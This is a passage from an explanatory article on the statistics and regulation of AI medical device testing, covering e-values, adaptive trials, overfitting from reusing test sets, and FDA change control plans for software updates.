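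P(E ≥ 1/α at any time) ≤ α

For an α of 2.5%, the test declares success when E reaches 40.

A betting game shows why this works. Many players each start with $1 and play a game that is fair or unfavourable, so on average they can't end up with more than $1. If more than 1 in 40 reached $40 and stopped there, the average would be above $1. So at most 1 in 40 can reach $40, however often they count their money.

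For the stroke detector, the null hypothesis is a sensitivity of 80% or less, and the company hopes for 90%. Each e-value is the probability of the patient's result at 90% divided by its probability at 80%:

- If the software flags the patient, E is multiplied by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125.
- If it misses the patient, E is multiplied by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

At a true sensitivity of 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, as required. At 75% it is 0.97, so worse detectors are covered too. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) sets out a betting version in which the player stakes half of their current money on each patient being flagged, and a winning stake pays back 1.25 times its size.

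The number of misses determines when the software passes.

| Patients missed so far | Passes at patient number | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 100% |
| 5 | 66 | 92% |
| 10 | 101 | 90% |
| 20 | 170 | 88% |

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give the expected length of the trial. At a true sensitivity of 90%, each patient adds on average

0.9 × ln 1.125 + 0.1 × ln 0.5 = 0.1060 − 0.0693 = 0.0367

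The test needs to reach ln 40, or 3.69, which takes about 3.69/0.0367, or 100, patients on average, though individual trials vary a lot. If the company stops at 200 patients at the latest, the detector passes about 92% of the time, compared with 97% for the single test on 200 patients. A single test with 92% power would need about 145 patients.

### What the flexibility costs

A good detector can finish early, but a borderline one needs much more data than it would in a single test. Flagging 172 of 200 cases was enough to pass the single test, but it gives an E of only 2.3. Even if the company had known in advance to bet on the observed sensitivity of 86%, E would be about 12.

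The choice of bet affects power but not the type I error rate. If a company bets on 90% sensitivity when the true sensitivity is 85%, E shrinks slightly on average, even though the product is better than the standard. If it bets on 85% instead, the multipliers are 1.0625 and 0.75, and the trial needs about 440 patients on average.

Sokolova and Sokolov compared the methods in their simulated trial, now with a treatment that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%.

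| Method, with 20 looks | Type I error rate | Power | Average patients per group if the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential, O'Brien-Fleming type | 2.5% | 86% | 140 |
| E-values | 1.2% | 72% | 139 |
| Calibrated Bayesian | 2.0% | 69% | 134 |

E-values therefore reduced power by 14 percentage points and led to almost no reduction in the number of patients needed. The Bayesian method has low power mainly because it uses the same 99.8% threshold at every look, which makes early success too easy relative to late success, as Pocock's boundary does. Bayesian analysis does not inherently have this problem.

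The gap is wider for small effects. In a simulation based on the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone for COVID-19, with 2,000 patients per group and a fall in deaths from 25.7% to 22.9%, e-values had 31% power. A single conventional test would have about 54% power by the usual approximation.

The paper also reports that with a look after every pair of patients, e-values have 75% power and the group sequential test has only 10%. That result is hard to believe, because an O'Brien-Fleming boundary is only slightly higher for 200 looks than for 20, so power should barely fall. The simulated group sequential test also had a type I error rate of 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%, which suggests that it was miscalibrated, probably because the test statistic is unstable when there are only a few patients.

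The test has less power, but the company can extend the trial. If E is 12 after 200 patients, the company can recruit more and continue multiplying, even if nobody planned to. It can't do this after a conventional test has used all its alpha and failed.

The two approaches in this section differ because the Bayesian threshold for the running total depends on prior belief. Suppose a Bayesian believes that half of all such detectors have 80% sensitivity and half have 90%. The posterior probability of 90% sensitivity reaches 97.5% when E reaches 39, which is almost the same rule as before. If the Bayesian instead believes that nine in ten have 90% sensitivity, an E of 4.3 is enough, and a detector with 80% sensitivity could pass up to 23% of the time.

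### Recent attempts to recover the lost power

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that much of this loss of power is avoidable. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example in which an ordinary test of 100 observations has 91% power and the standard sequential test has 79%, or 47% if it must estimate the effect size as the data arrive. They then show that recalculating the conditional error from the previous section after every patient turns any fixed test into an anytime-valid one that gives the same answer at the end.

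Suppose the company plans the single test on 200 patients, and the software has flagged 132 of the first 150. To pass, it must flag at least 40 of the remaining 50, which a detector with 80% sensitivity would do 58% of the time. The conditional error is therefore 58%, and the company could run a new test of the same software on new patients with a false-positive rate as high as 58%.

The method doesn't reduce the power of the final test, but it rarely ends a trial much sooner. The detector passes early only when success is certain, which happens when it flags its 172nd patient. With 90% sensitivity, that takes about 191 patients.

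A company can stop sooner if it accepts a slightly stricter final test. Koning and van Meer cite a 1982 result that, for a final test at level α, stopping when the conditional error reaches γ gives a type I error rate of at most α/γ. With a final test at 2.25% and a γ of 90%, the type I error rate is at most 2.5%. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) also set a threshold on the conditional error and report near-optimal power with substantial savings in sample size.

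Baas and colleagues change the bets instead. Standard bets maximise long-run growth, but a trial has a limited number of patients. Suppose E is 12, the target is 20, one patient remains, and a full bet would double the money. The standard bet in their example stakes 60%, so a win brings E only to 19.2. With 67% staked, a win would reach the target. Their method works backwards from the last patient to find the best bet in every situation. In trials of up to 50 patients without a control group, it matched or beat a conventional adaptive design, while the standard e-value did worse. However, the version that maximises power seldom succeeds early.

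Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, prove that adaptive designs and e-value tests are formally equivalent, since dividing the conditional error by α gives an e-value. In the stroke alert trial, a conditional error of 5.8% would give an e-value of 2.3. The equivalence explains why these results keep showing the same trade-off. Adaptive designs usually spend the whole permitted error by the planned end, while e-value tests usually hold some back so that the trial can continue afterwards, and no test can fully do both.

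### What regulators have said about anytime-valid tests

Regulators have said very little about e-values. The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials of drugs does not mention them, as Sokolova and Sokolov point out, and E20 by design does not discuss particular statistical methods. Sokolova and Sokolov expect reviewers to be unfamiliar with e-values and suggest reporting p-values alongside them, since 1 divided by the highest e-value so far is a valid p-value.

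A company that fixes its looks in advance, as recommended in E20, can use a group sequential test, which will usually give it more power than e-values would. In a pivotal trial, e-values are therefore most useful as protection in case the looks don't go to schedule. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest running them alongside a group sequential test and basing the decision on that test. If the company could claim success when either method met its 2.5% threshold, the combined type I error rate could be as high as 5%.

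Early stopping can exaggerate the result even when Ville's inequality holds. A detector that passes after 32 straight successes has an observed sensitivity of 100%, which is almost certainly too high. The inequality also requires that, under the null hypothesis, each new patient has at most an 80% chance of being flagged, regardless of earlier results. If staff respond to a few misses by recruiting from a hospital with larger, clearer blockages, a detector with sensitivity below 80% in ordinary use can reach the threshold of 40 far more often than 2.5% of the time.

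## Testing successive versions on the same data

The methods in the last three sections depend on a supply of new patients, which software companies often don't have. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that good test data are hard to collect, so companies want to test each update on the cases they already have.

A set of test scans becomes weaker evidence as a developer uses the results to design new versions of the software. Each redesign partly tunes the software to those particular patients, so later scores tend to be too high.

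### Fifty versions and 100 cases

Suppose a developer tests 50 versions of a program on the same 100 cases. Each version gives the right answer for 80% of patients, and we assume for now that the versions make their errors independently. Each score then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 cases. The highest of 50 independent normal values is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version should get about 80 + 2.25 × 4 = 89 cases right, or 89%. On 100 new cases, the same version would score 80% on average.

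A formal test on the old cases does not solve the problem. To show an accuracy above 80% at the 2.5% level, a version must get at least 89 cases right. Each version has a 1.3% chance of doing this, but there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 50 will.

A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 50 versions, each has to pass at the 0.05% level, which takes 93 correct answers. This works if the developer chose all 50 versions without seeing any results, but it can fail if they used early results to design later versions.

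Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much a developer can gain from feedback, using an attack that requires no medical knowledge. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. On average, these submissions have a few more right answers than wrong ones, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 200 random submissions on 100 cases, the best submission would score about 64% and the vote about 78%, but the vote would still be right only half the time for new patients.

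Even a careful analyst can inflate a test score by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 measurements. The labels were random, so no program could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst looked for measurements that seemed related to the label in the training set, and kept only those that showed the same relationship in the test set. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on the test set. The score was inflated because the analyst had checked each measurement against the test set, which looked like a precaution.

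### Limiting what the developer learns

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the test set:

1. It compares a version's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the test set.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, it reports the training accuracy. Random noise shifts the threshold slightly.
3. If the difference is larger, it reports the test accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
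4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, if a program scores 86% in training and 84% on the test set, the developer sees 86% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the scores are 95% and 83%, the gap exceeds the threshold, so the developer sees the test score with random noise added, which might be 82% or 84%. Adding noise this way comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. Removing one patient would barely change the likely answers, so the developer can learn little about individual cases.

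In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 measurements that were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to 4 points, which is more than the hypothetical 3-point noninferiority margin for ContaCT in the opening section.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for online competitions, in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reports a new score only if a version beats the previous best by more than a set step, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the step. With a step of 2 points and a previous best of 82%, the Ladder reports 82% again for a version that scores 83.5%, and 84% for one that scores 84.6%. A developer who starts at 80% can therefore receive at most ten new scores, however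 many versions they submit.

In a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the majority-vote attack quickly inflated scores under the ordinary rule of reporting every result but gained little against the Ladder. The Ladder still reveals the best score so far, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack that exploits this.

A stricter rule is to tell the developer only whether each version passed. The developer can still adapt by building one kind of update after a pass and another after a failure. Three rounds allow 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible versions, and T rounds allow 2^T − 1. The developer builds only one version per round, but their strategy determines what they would have built after every possible sequence of results. The test cases affect only which of these versions get built, so a correction for testing all 2^T − 1 of them is valid.

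Fifty rounds give about 10^15 possible versions, but the number of test cases needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. The table uses the formulas in the two papers to show how many cases guarantee, with 95% probability, that the scores of 50 versions are within 5 percentage points of the truth.

| What the developer hears during development | Test cases needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|
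| Nothing | about 1,500 |
| Pass or fail | about 7,700 |
| Scores from the Ladder | about 260,000 |
| Scores from Thresholdout, with a budget of one | about 5 million |

The guarantees differ slightly. The Ladder's covers only the best score so far, while Thresholdout's ends when the budget runs out. The guarantees hold even for the worst possible developer, and both algorithms can work well on far fewer cases than the guarantees require, as Thresholdout did with 10,000. But a company with 300 test cases cannot offer a regulator any of these guarantees.

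### Passing on the unused error

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues tried to make pass-or-fail reports practical for small test sets. Jean Feng also co-wrote the 2019 paper that supplied the ContaCT examples. Four of the five co-authors on the 2022 paper worked at the FDA, but the paper is not an official FDA position.

The tree of possible tests over T rounds contains 2^T − 1 hypotheses. An equal Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error evenly among them, which wastes most of it on versions that the developer will never build. With three rounds and a total error of 2.5%, each of the seven possible tests gets 0.36%.

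The company can instead divide the allowed error unequally among the tests in advance and reuse part of it after each success, which statisticians call alpha recycling. Suppose it gives 1.3% to the first test and 0.2% to each of the other six. When a version passes, 80% of its allowance moves to the next test. Another 16% is available for the test after that, in case the next version fails.

| Results so far | Level for the next test |
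|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| Pass | 1.24% |
| Fail | 0.2% |
| Pass, pass | 1.19% |
| Pass, fail | 0.41% |
| Fail, pass | 0.36% |
| Fail, fail | 0.2% |

Recycling keeps the family-wise error rate at 2.5%. If the version that passed was good, no error has occurred and its allowance is still available. If it was bad, a false approval has already occurred, and the family-wise rate does not count later ones. The guarantee therefore limits the chance of a first false approval but not the number that could follow.

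Feng and colleagues gain further power by using the similarity between versions. Suppose two successive versions each have an allowance of 1.25%, and their test scores have a correlation of 0.9. If the first version fails, the second is unlikely to pass by luck on the same cases. The company can therefore test the second version at about 2.1% while keeping the chance of a failure followed by a false pass at 1.25%. The calculation is the same as for alpha spending at interim analyses.

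One of their procedures applies this correction to each run of failures after a pass. Another requires the developer to write an exact plan for hypothetical updates, including the data and training method. A computer builds and scores these planned versions, but the developer never sees the scores and nobody releases them as software. The closer the real updates are to the planned ones, the less strict the tests of the real updates need to be. If the developer follows the plan exactly, the correction grows roughly with the number of versions rather than with the size of the tree.

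### How the procedures performed

In their first simulation, Feng and colleagues gave a developer the best possible initial model, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes and tested each on the same 100 cases. Whenever a change passed, the developer made the next one in the same direction. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it.

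The naive procedure tested every proposal at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests. It approved at least one inferior version in 75% of the simulations. By the end, its results typically indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. These errors occurred even though the developer was told only "pass" or "fail", so restricting the feedback gave too little protection without a correction. All the corrected procedures kept the rate of false approval within the 10% target.

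The second simulation measured how many good updates each procedure would approve. The developer retrained a model as new data arrived and could test up to 15 updates on 800 cases. The ordinary Bonferroni correction approved about 2 updates on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, adding the correction for similar versions raised it to 5, and the procedure with planned updates reached 5.5. The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 under the best procedure and 0.75 under Bonferroni. Most of the improvement came from recycling, which is the easiest part to carry out.

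They then used real records from intensive care units to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They trained the first model on 40 admissions, added more one at a time, and tested up to 15 updates on 500 other admissions. To pass, an update had to improve AUC and keep the average predicted risk within 5 percentage points of the actual rate. The procedures ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

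A company with a mature product would probably see less benefit. A model trained on 40 patients has a lot of room to improve, while the tenth update to a commercial stroke detector might raise its sensitivity by half a percentage point. A few hundred cases are too few to detect a gain that small, whatever correction is used. The 10% error rate in these experiments is also four times the usual 2.5%.

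Adding noise worked less well in an earlier study by Gossmann and colleagues (2021), some of whom also worked on the 2022 paper. They repeatedly retrained five kinds of machine learning model and tested them on one fairly small test set. According to the FDA's summary, ordinary reuse of the test set substantially inflated the measured AUC. Thresholdout, which adds noise, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain.

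### Whether reuse does this much harm in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, with less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined a competition on the contest website Kaggle in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 photographs and the final ranking used 8,400 others. After 1,785 submissions, the differences between public and final scores were mostly within the range expected from chance. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and also found little evidence of serious overfitting.

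In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a heavily used image recognition benchmark. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated use of the old test set was not the main cause of the drop.

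Part of the explanation may be that most developers use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the last one. Blum and Hardt point out that these developers are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. The best entries in the photograph competition failed on roughly the same pictures, and Horia Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that such similarity protects test sets from the effects of overuse.

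The similarity between versions has a large effect in the example of 50 versions with 80% accuracy. The last column of the table assumes that their scores have a correlation of 0.9, which means that exactly one of any two versions is right on about 3% of cases.

| Test cases | Average excess of the best score, independent errors | Average excess, similar versions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points | 2.8 points |
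| 300 | 5.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 3,600 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 50,000 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

The reassuring evidence comes from test sets like those in the bottom two rows, where the highest score among 50 similar versions overstates accuracy only slightly. Medical test sets are usually much smaller. With 300 participants, the median that Lin and colleagues found, the highest score would overstate accuracy by more than half of a 3-point noninferiority margin. Small test sets also make it easier for a developer to examine every error and adjust the software for each, which is practical with 28 missed strokes but not with thousands of misclassified photographs.

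Competitions and benchmarks also mainly need to rank models correctly, while a regulator usually needs to know whether a product meets a fixed standard. The ImageNet models largely kept their order, but an 11-point drop would take a detector from 90% sensitivity to 79%, below an 80% threshold. Public benchmarks therefore give some evidence that ordinary developers do not behave like attackers, but little reason to trust a score from a small medical test set after many rounds of development.

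### What the FDA says about reuse

The FDA addresses the reuse of test data most directly in its 2022 guidance on clinical tests of radiology software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. The agency says it "discourages repeated use of test data in evaluating device performance". If the company has retrained the algorithm since the last test, the agency encourages it to use new, independent cases. If the company has changed only the way the software displays its marks, the old cases may be acceptable with new readers who know nothing about the earlier results.

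A company that still wants to reuse cases should show that this does not introduce unreasonable bias. The guidance recommends several controls:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing.
- Retire cases from outdated equipment or scanning methods.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how often each case can be used.
- Keep the data behind a "firewall", so that developers see only summary results.
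- Log who used the data, under what conditions and with what result.

It does not give a number for the limit. If a company draws 200 cases at random from a fixed archive of 1,000 for each test, any two tests share 40 cases on average. After ten tests, the company has used about 89% of the archive at least once, so the archive has to grow quickly to keep supplying unused cases.

For updates under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA asks companies to explain how they will handle repeated testing on the same data. The agency issued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the 2024 version, it expects companies to collect new data for updates that need training or testing. It also asks them to sequester test data, which means that manufacturers "do not have access to the test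 data set" for development.

An appendix to that text lists questions for companies to consider, including how they will prevent bias if they plan to use test data several times, in particular bias from manufacturers "learning substantial information about the test data set and results". The appendix does not name a method or set a limit on the resulting error. A company could answer with Feng and colleagues' procedure, with a firewall and an access log, or by collecting fresh cases for every update. Fresh cases remove the reuse problem, but a series of slightly worse updates can still lower performance.

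Pass-or-fail reports are hard to reconcile with another part of the guidance, which asks companies to tell users how each update changes performance. If the label for version 4 gives its sensitivity on the reused test set to the nearest tenth of a point, the developers of version 5 learn more than whether version 4 passed. The company could calculate the published figure on separate cases that aren't used to decide which updates pass, but this would require the extra data it was trying to avoid collecting.

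### Whether companies must disclose failed tests

For updates under a PCCP, the FDA wants the company to commit in advance to recording any failure it cannot resolve and withholding that update. The company may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. This is reasonable, but companies have much more reason to look for corrupted files after a failure than after a pass, so the exception gives a product extra chances to pass.

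Before a product's first authorisation, the duty to disclose is less specific. US regulations require a company applying through 510(k) to state that it has omitted no material fact. An application for premarket approval must also discuss other information relevant to safety and effectiveness that the company knows or reasonably should know. A failed pivotal study would almost certainly have to be disclosed, but a poor score on tuning data during routine development probably would not. Neither rule mentions an earlier version that failed on the same test set.

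The FDA comes closest to asking for this information in another 2022 guidance document, on radiology detection software, where it requests "a history of the accrual and use of both training and test databases". A complete history would show how many versions the company had tried on the test cases. But the FDA only recommends providing it, for one type of product, and does not explicitly ask for the result of each test. Without that history, a reviewer who reads that a stroke detector flagged 172 of 200 patients cannot tell whether it was the first version the company tested on them or the third.

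## Authorising software updates in advance

The FDA reviews a particular version of a device. If a company retrains its stroke detection software six months later, the new version can flag different patients. Under US regulations, a 510(k) device needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if the company makes a major change to its intended use. For a device with premarket approval, a change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement to the approval. A company that wanted to retrain every quarter might therefore have to apply four times a year or keep selling an older version.

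A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids these repeat applications. The company itself decides whether to release each update, using tests the regulator approved along with the device.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A device updated under a plan must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Section 515C covers premarket approval and 510(k). The FDA authorises plans for De Novo devices under its De Novo powers.

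The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. In *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, Al-Faruque (2024) reports that the final version widens the draft's focus from machine learning to AI more broadly and adds a section on version control. The law applies to all devices, but the FDA's general guidance, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), was still a draft in May 2026.

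The FDA reissued the AI guidance on 18 August 2025, apparently for political reasons. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) reports that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies. In the December 2024 text, the FDA had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from a Biden executive order and had described the guidance as consistent with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The recommendations to companies seem unchanged, since Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same three-part plan and six examples, on the same pages as before.

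The guidance is not binding, but a company must follow its plan once it is authorised. If a company releases a significant update that departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned updates. The FDA recommends limiting these to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. They may include better performance from retraining on new data, support for another make of scanner, or better results in a particular group of patients within the original population. The company should state how often it expects to update the software and whether every hospital will get the same version. It should also state whether people will make the changes or the software will make them automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic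 updates but suggests that companies limit how much these can change the software.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will make and test each change.

| Part of the protocol | What the company settles in advance |
|---|---|
| Data management | Where new cases come from, how to set the reference standard, and how to keep developers away from the test cases |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data |
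| Performance evaluation | The study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria |
| Update procedures | How the update reaches users, what they learn about it, how the company monitors it, and whether it can restore an earlier version |

The retraining part is harder to write if another company supplies the underlying model and can change it.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. For each change, it compares a version of the device with only that change to the unchanged device. It also covers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all.

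The FDA authorises a plan only if it is satisfied with both the device and every planned change. If the company cannot fix the problems with its plan, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

### From retraining to release: an intensive care alarm

One example in the guidance is software that monitors heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the company retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the false alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity stays within a noninferiority margin of the original device's.

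The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90%, the margin is 3 percentage points, and the plan calls for retraining once the company has data from 5,000 new patients. At that point, the company retrains the model and runs the original and new versions on the same 1,000 recorded episodes of instability, which the developers have never seen. The table shows two possible results.

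| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes the original detected | 900 | 900 |
| Detected by the original but missed by the update | 35 | 45 |
| Missed by the original but detected by the update | 28 | 25 |
| Change in sensitivity | −0.7 points | −2.0 points |
| Lower 95% confidence limit | −2.3 points | −3.6 points |
| Within the 3-point margin? | Yes | No |

Only the episodes on which the versions disagree add uncertainty to the comparison. Update A has 63 such episodes, so the standard error is about √63/1,000, or 0.8 points, and the lower limit is 1.96 standard errors below −0.7.

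If update A also reduces false alarms significantly, the company can release it without sending the FDA a new application. The company updates the labelling, tells users what has changed, and records the change and the analysis in its quality system, the set of internal procedures and records that US rules require.

Update B fails because the data do not rule out a loss of more than 3 points, even though the observed loss is only 2. The company must record the failure and withhold the update unless it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, such as wrong times on one hospital's monitors, and the update passes a repeat test.

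It is less clear whether bad luck counts as such a cause. An update exactly as sensitive as the original would fail about 46% of the time if the test used 300 episodes instead of 1,000 and the rate of disagreement was the same as for update A. A company whose update failed such a test would have good reason to want another.

The FDA also does not specify how many more candidates the company may build for the same planned change. If the company builds five that are each exactly 3 points worse than the original, and tests each on a different set of patients, the chance that at least one meets the sensitivity criterion is about 12%.

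A better model can also fall outside the plan. In the FDA's second version of this example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan includes no method for testing predictions. In another example, a planned update to software that recommends ventilator settings also needs a new submission, because the company has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

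### Which version an update has to match

The FDA wants companies to compare each update with both the original device and the last modified version. These comparisons protect against different problems.

Suppose the alarm starts at 90% sensitivity and each update loses 2 points. If the company compares each update only with the previous version, every loss is within the 3-point margin, but sensitivity falls to 80% after five updates. Comparing each update with the original version would show a 4-point loss at the second update, which is outside the margin.

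Suppose the original version has a sensitivity of 90%, the first update raises it to 95%, and the second lowers it to 88%. The second update could pass a comparison with the original because it is only 2 points worse, but hospitals already using the first update would lose 7 points by installing it. Comparing the second update with the first would reveal the 7-point drop.

Both comparisons are fairly easy with software, since a company can keep every old version and run it on new cases. However, asking for a comparison is weaker than requiring the update to pass it. In the alarm example, the FDA sets the sensitivity margin only against the original device, and none of its other five examples explicitly sets a criterion against the last modified version. The examples are short and do not cover a long series of updates, but a company could follow them closely and still release the version that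 loses 7 points.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been updated under a plan authorised in advance. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same preset endpoints for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the company had to show that the new version was noninferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients. Reusing the endpoints stops the company from lowering its standard, but it does not by itself preserve the original's performance. If an original device had to exceed 80% sensitivity and reached 90%, an update with 85% could meet the same endpoint in a large enough test. The subgroup comparison gives further protection, though the result for a subgroup is imprecise if it includes too few patients.

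### How updates affect later 510(k) applications

If a company uses a predicate that has a plan, section 515C also requires it to compare its own device with the predicate as the FDA originally authorised it, before any changes under the plan.

If the predicate's sensitivity was 90% before any updates, a competitor has to match that figure, even if updates have since reduced it to 88% or raised it to 94%. The rule therefore prevents unreviewed losses from lowering the standard for later products, but it also prevents improvements from raising it.

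This changes once the updated device goes through its own 510(k) review, perhaps because the company wants to add a feature not in the plan. After the FDA clears it, the updated version can serve as a predicate. During that review, the company must compare the updated device with the version from before the updates, and the FDA looks at the updated device's current performance. But the agency does not intend to review again whether the updates made under the plan were adequate. An 88% version found substantially equivalent to the 90% version could therefore become the starting point for later devices. A new plan authorised with it would presumably also treat it as the original, so a new 3-point margin would start from 88%.

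### No limit on error across all updates

The FDA sets no limit on the chance of a false approval across all the updates under a plan. It asks for statistical tests and acceptance criteria for each change but does not specify an error rate even for a single test. The company must describe the "cumulative impact of implementing all modifications", but it could do this by discussing how the changes interact, without calculating the probability of an error.

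Suppose a company retrains the alarm every quarter for three years and tests each version on new patients at the 2.5% level. If all 12 versions are exactly 3 points less sensitive than the original, the chance that at least one meets the sensitivity criterion is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%.

Plans that allow a different version for each hospital can involve many more tests. If 50 hospitals each have their own version, and every version is exactly at the margin, the chance of at least one false pass in a single round is 72%. On average, one or two hospitals would get a version that should have failed.

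A company could limit the total error itself, for example by dividing 2.5% equally among 12 updates. Each update would then get about 0.2%, which moves the lower confidence limit for update A from −2.3 to −2.97 points, so update A would still just pass. The recycling method of Feng and colleagues would usually be less strict than equal division after a successful update. The FDA could ask for this kind of correction when it reviews a plan, but it does not tell companies in its guidance to expect this.

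Companies that submit a separate 510(k) for each update also face no limit on total error. But each submission takes time and money, and an FDA reviewer sees the results. A plan removes both obstacles, so the error rate of the company's own tests matters more.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, used FDA databases to examine how many AI devices have such a plan and what information about it is public. Their research letter in JAMA Health Forum covers 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. The FDA authorised the first of these 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

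The researchers then checked the public information on each plan for four elements.

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

Overall, 72% reported all four, so about 12 of the 43 left out at least one. The 10% without a list of modifications are the most worrying, because a hospital cannot tell from the public record what the company may change. Most companies with a notification plan intended to use the labelling or instructions, and only a third planned to show a message in the software itself. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might not notice that the software has changed.

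Even a complete public summary is of limited use for measuring false approvals, because the FDA publishes it when it authorises the device, before the company has tested any updates under the plan. The labelling should later describe the updates the company releases, but failed tests go into the company's own records.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and conclude that unidentified barriers must exist. The count may understate current interest, since companies had the final guidance for only about the last of the three years. A plan requires a company to choose its tests and thresholds before it knows what its next model will look like, so some companies may prefer to wait and submit a 510(k) once they have an update worth releasing.

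### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system must put it through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as substantial if the company determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the first assessment, so planned updates to a locked algorithm should generally be exempt too.

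*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the company must give. A company might provide a full protocol with margins and sample sizes, or it might describe a planned change only as "retraining on new data", which would give a notified body little basis for judging later versions. The Act also has no equivalent of the US rule on comparing an update with both earlier versions.

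A properly planned update that is exempt under the AI Act could still need a notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation before release. That regulation has no direct equivalent of the Act's concept of substantial modification, and notified bodies oversee changes partly through the manufacturer's quality system. The proposals to delay the Act's requirements for medical devices, or to stop applying most of them directly, make it uncertain when and how companies will use the exemption.

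### Britain and Canada

The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA published five joint principles for these plans in 2023. *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices*, an article in the trade publication Citeline, describes the principles as a foundation for harmonising the rules. Under the principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the product's whole life. The principles do not set an error rate or require any particular statistical test.

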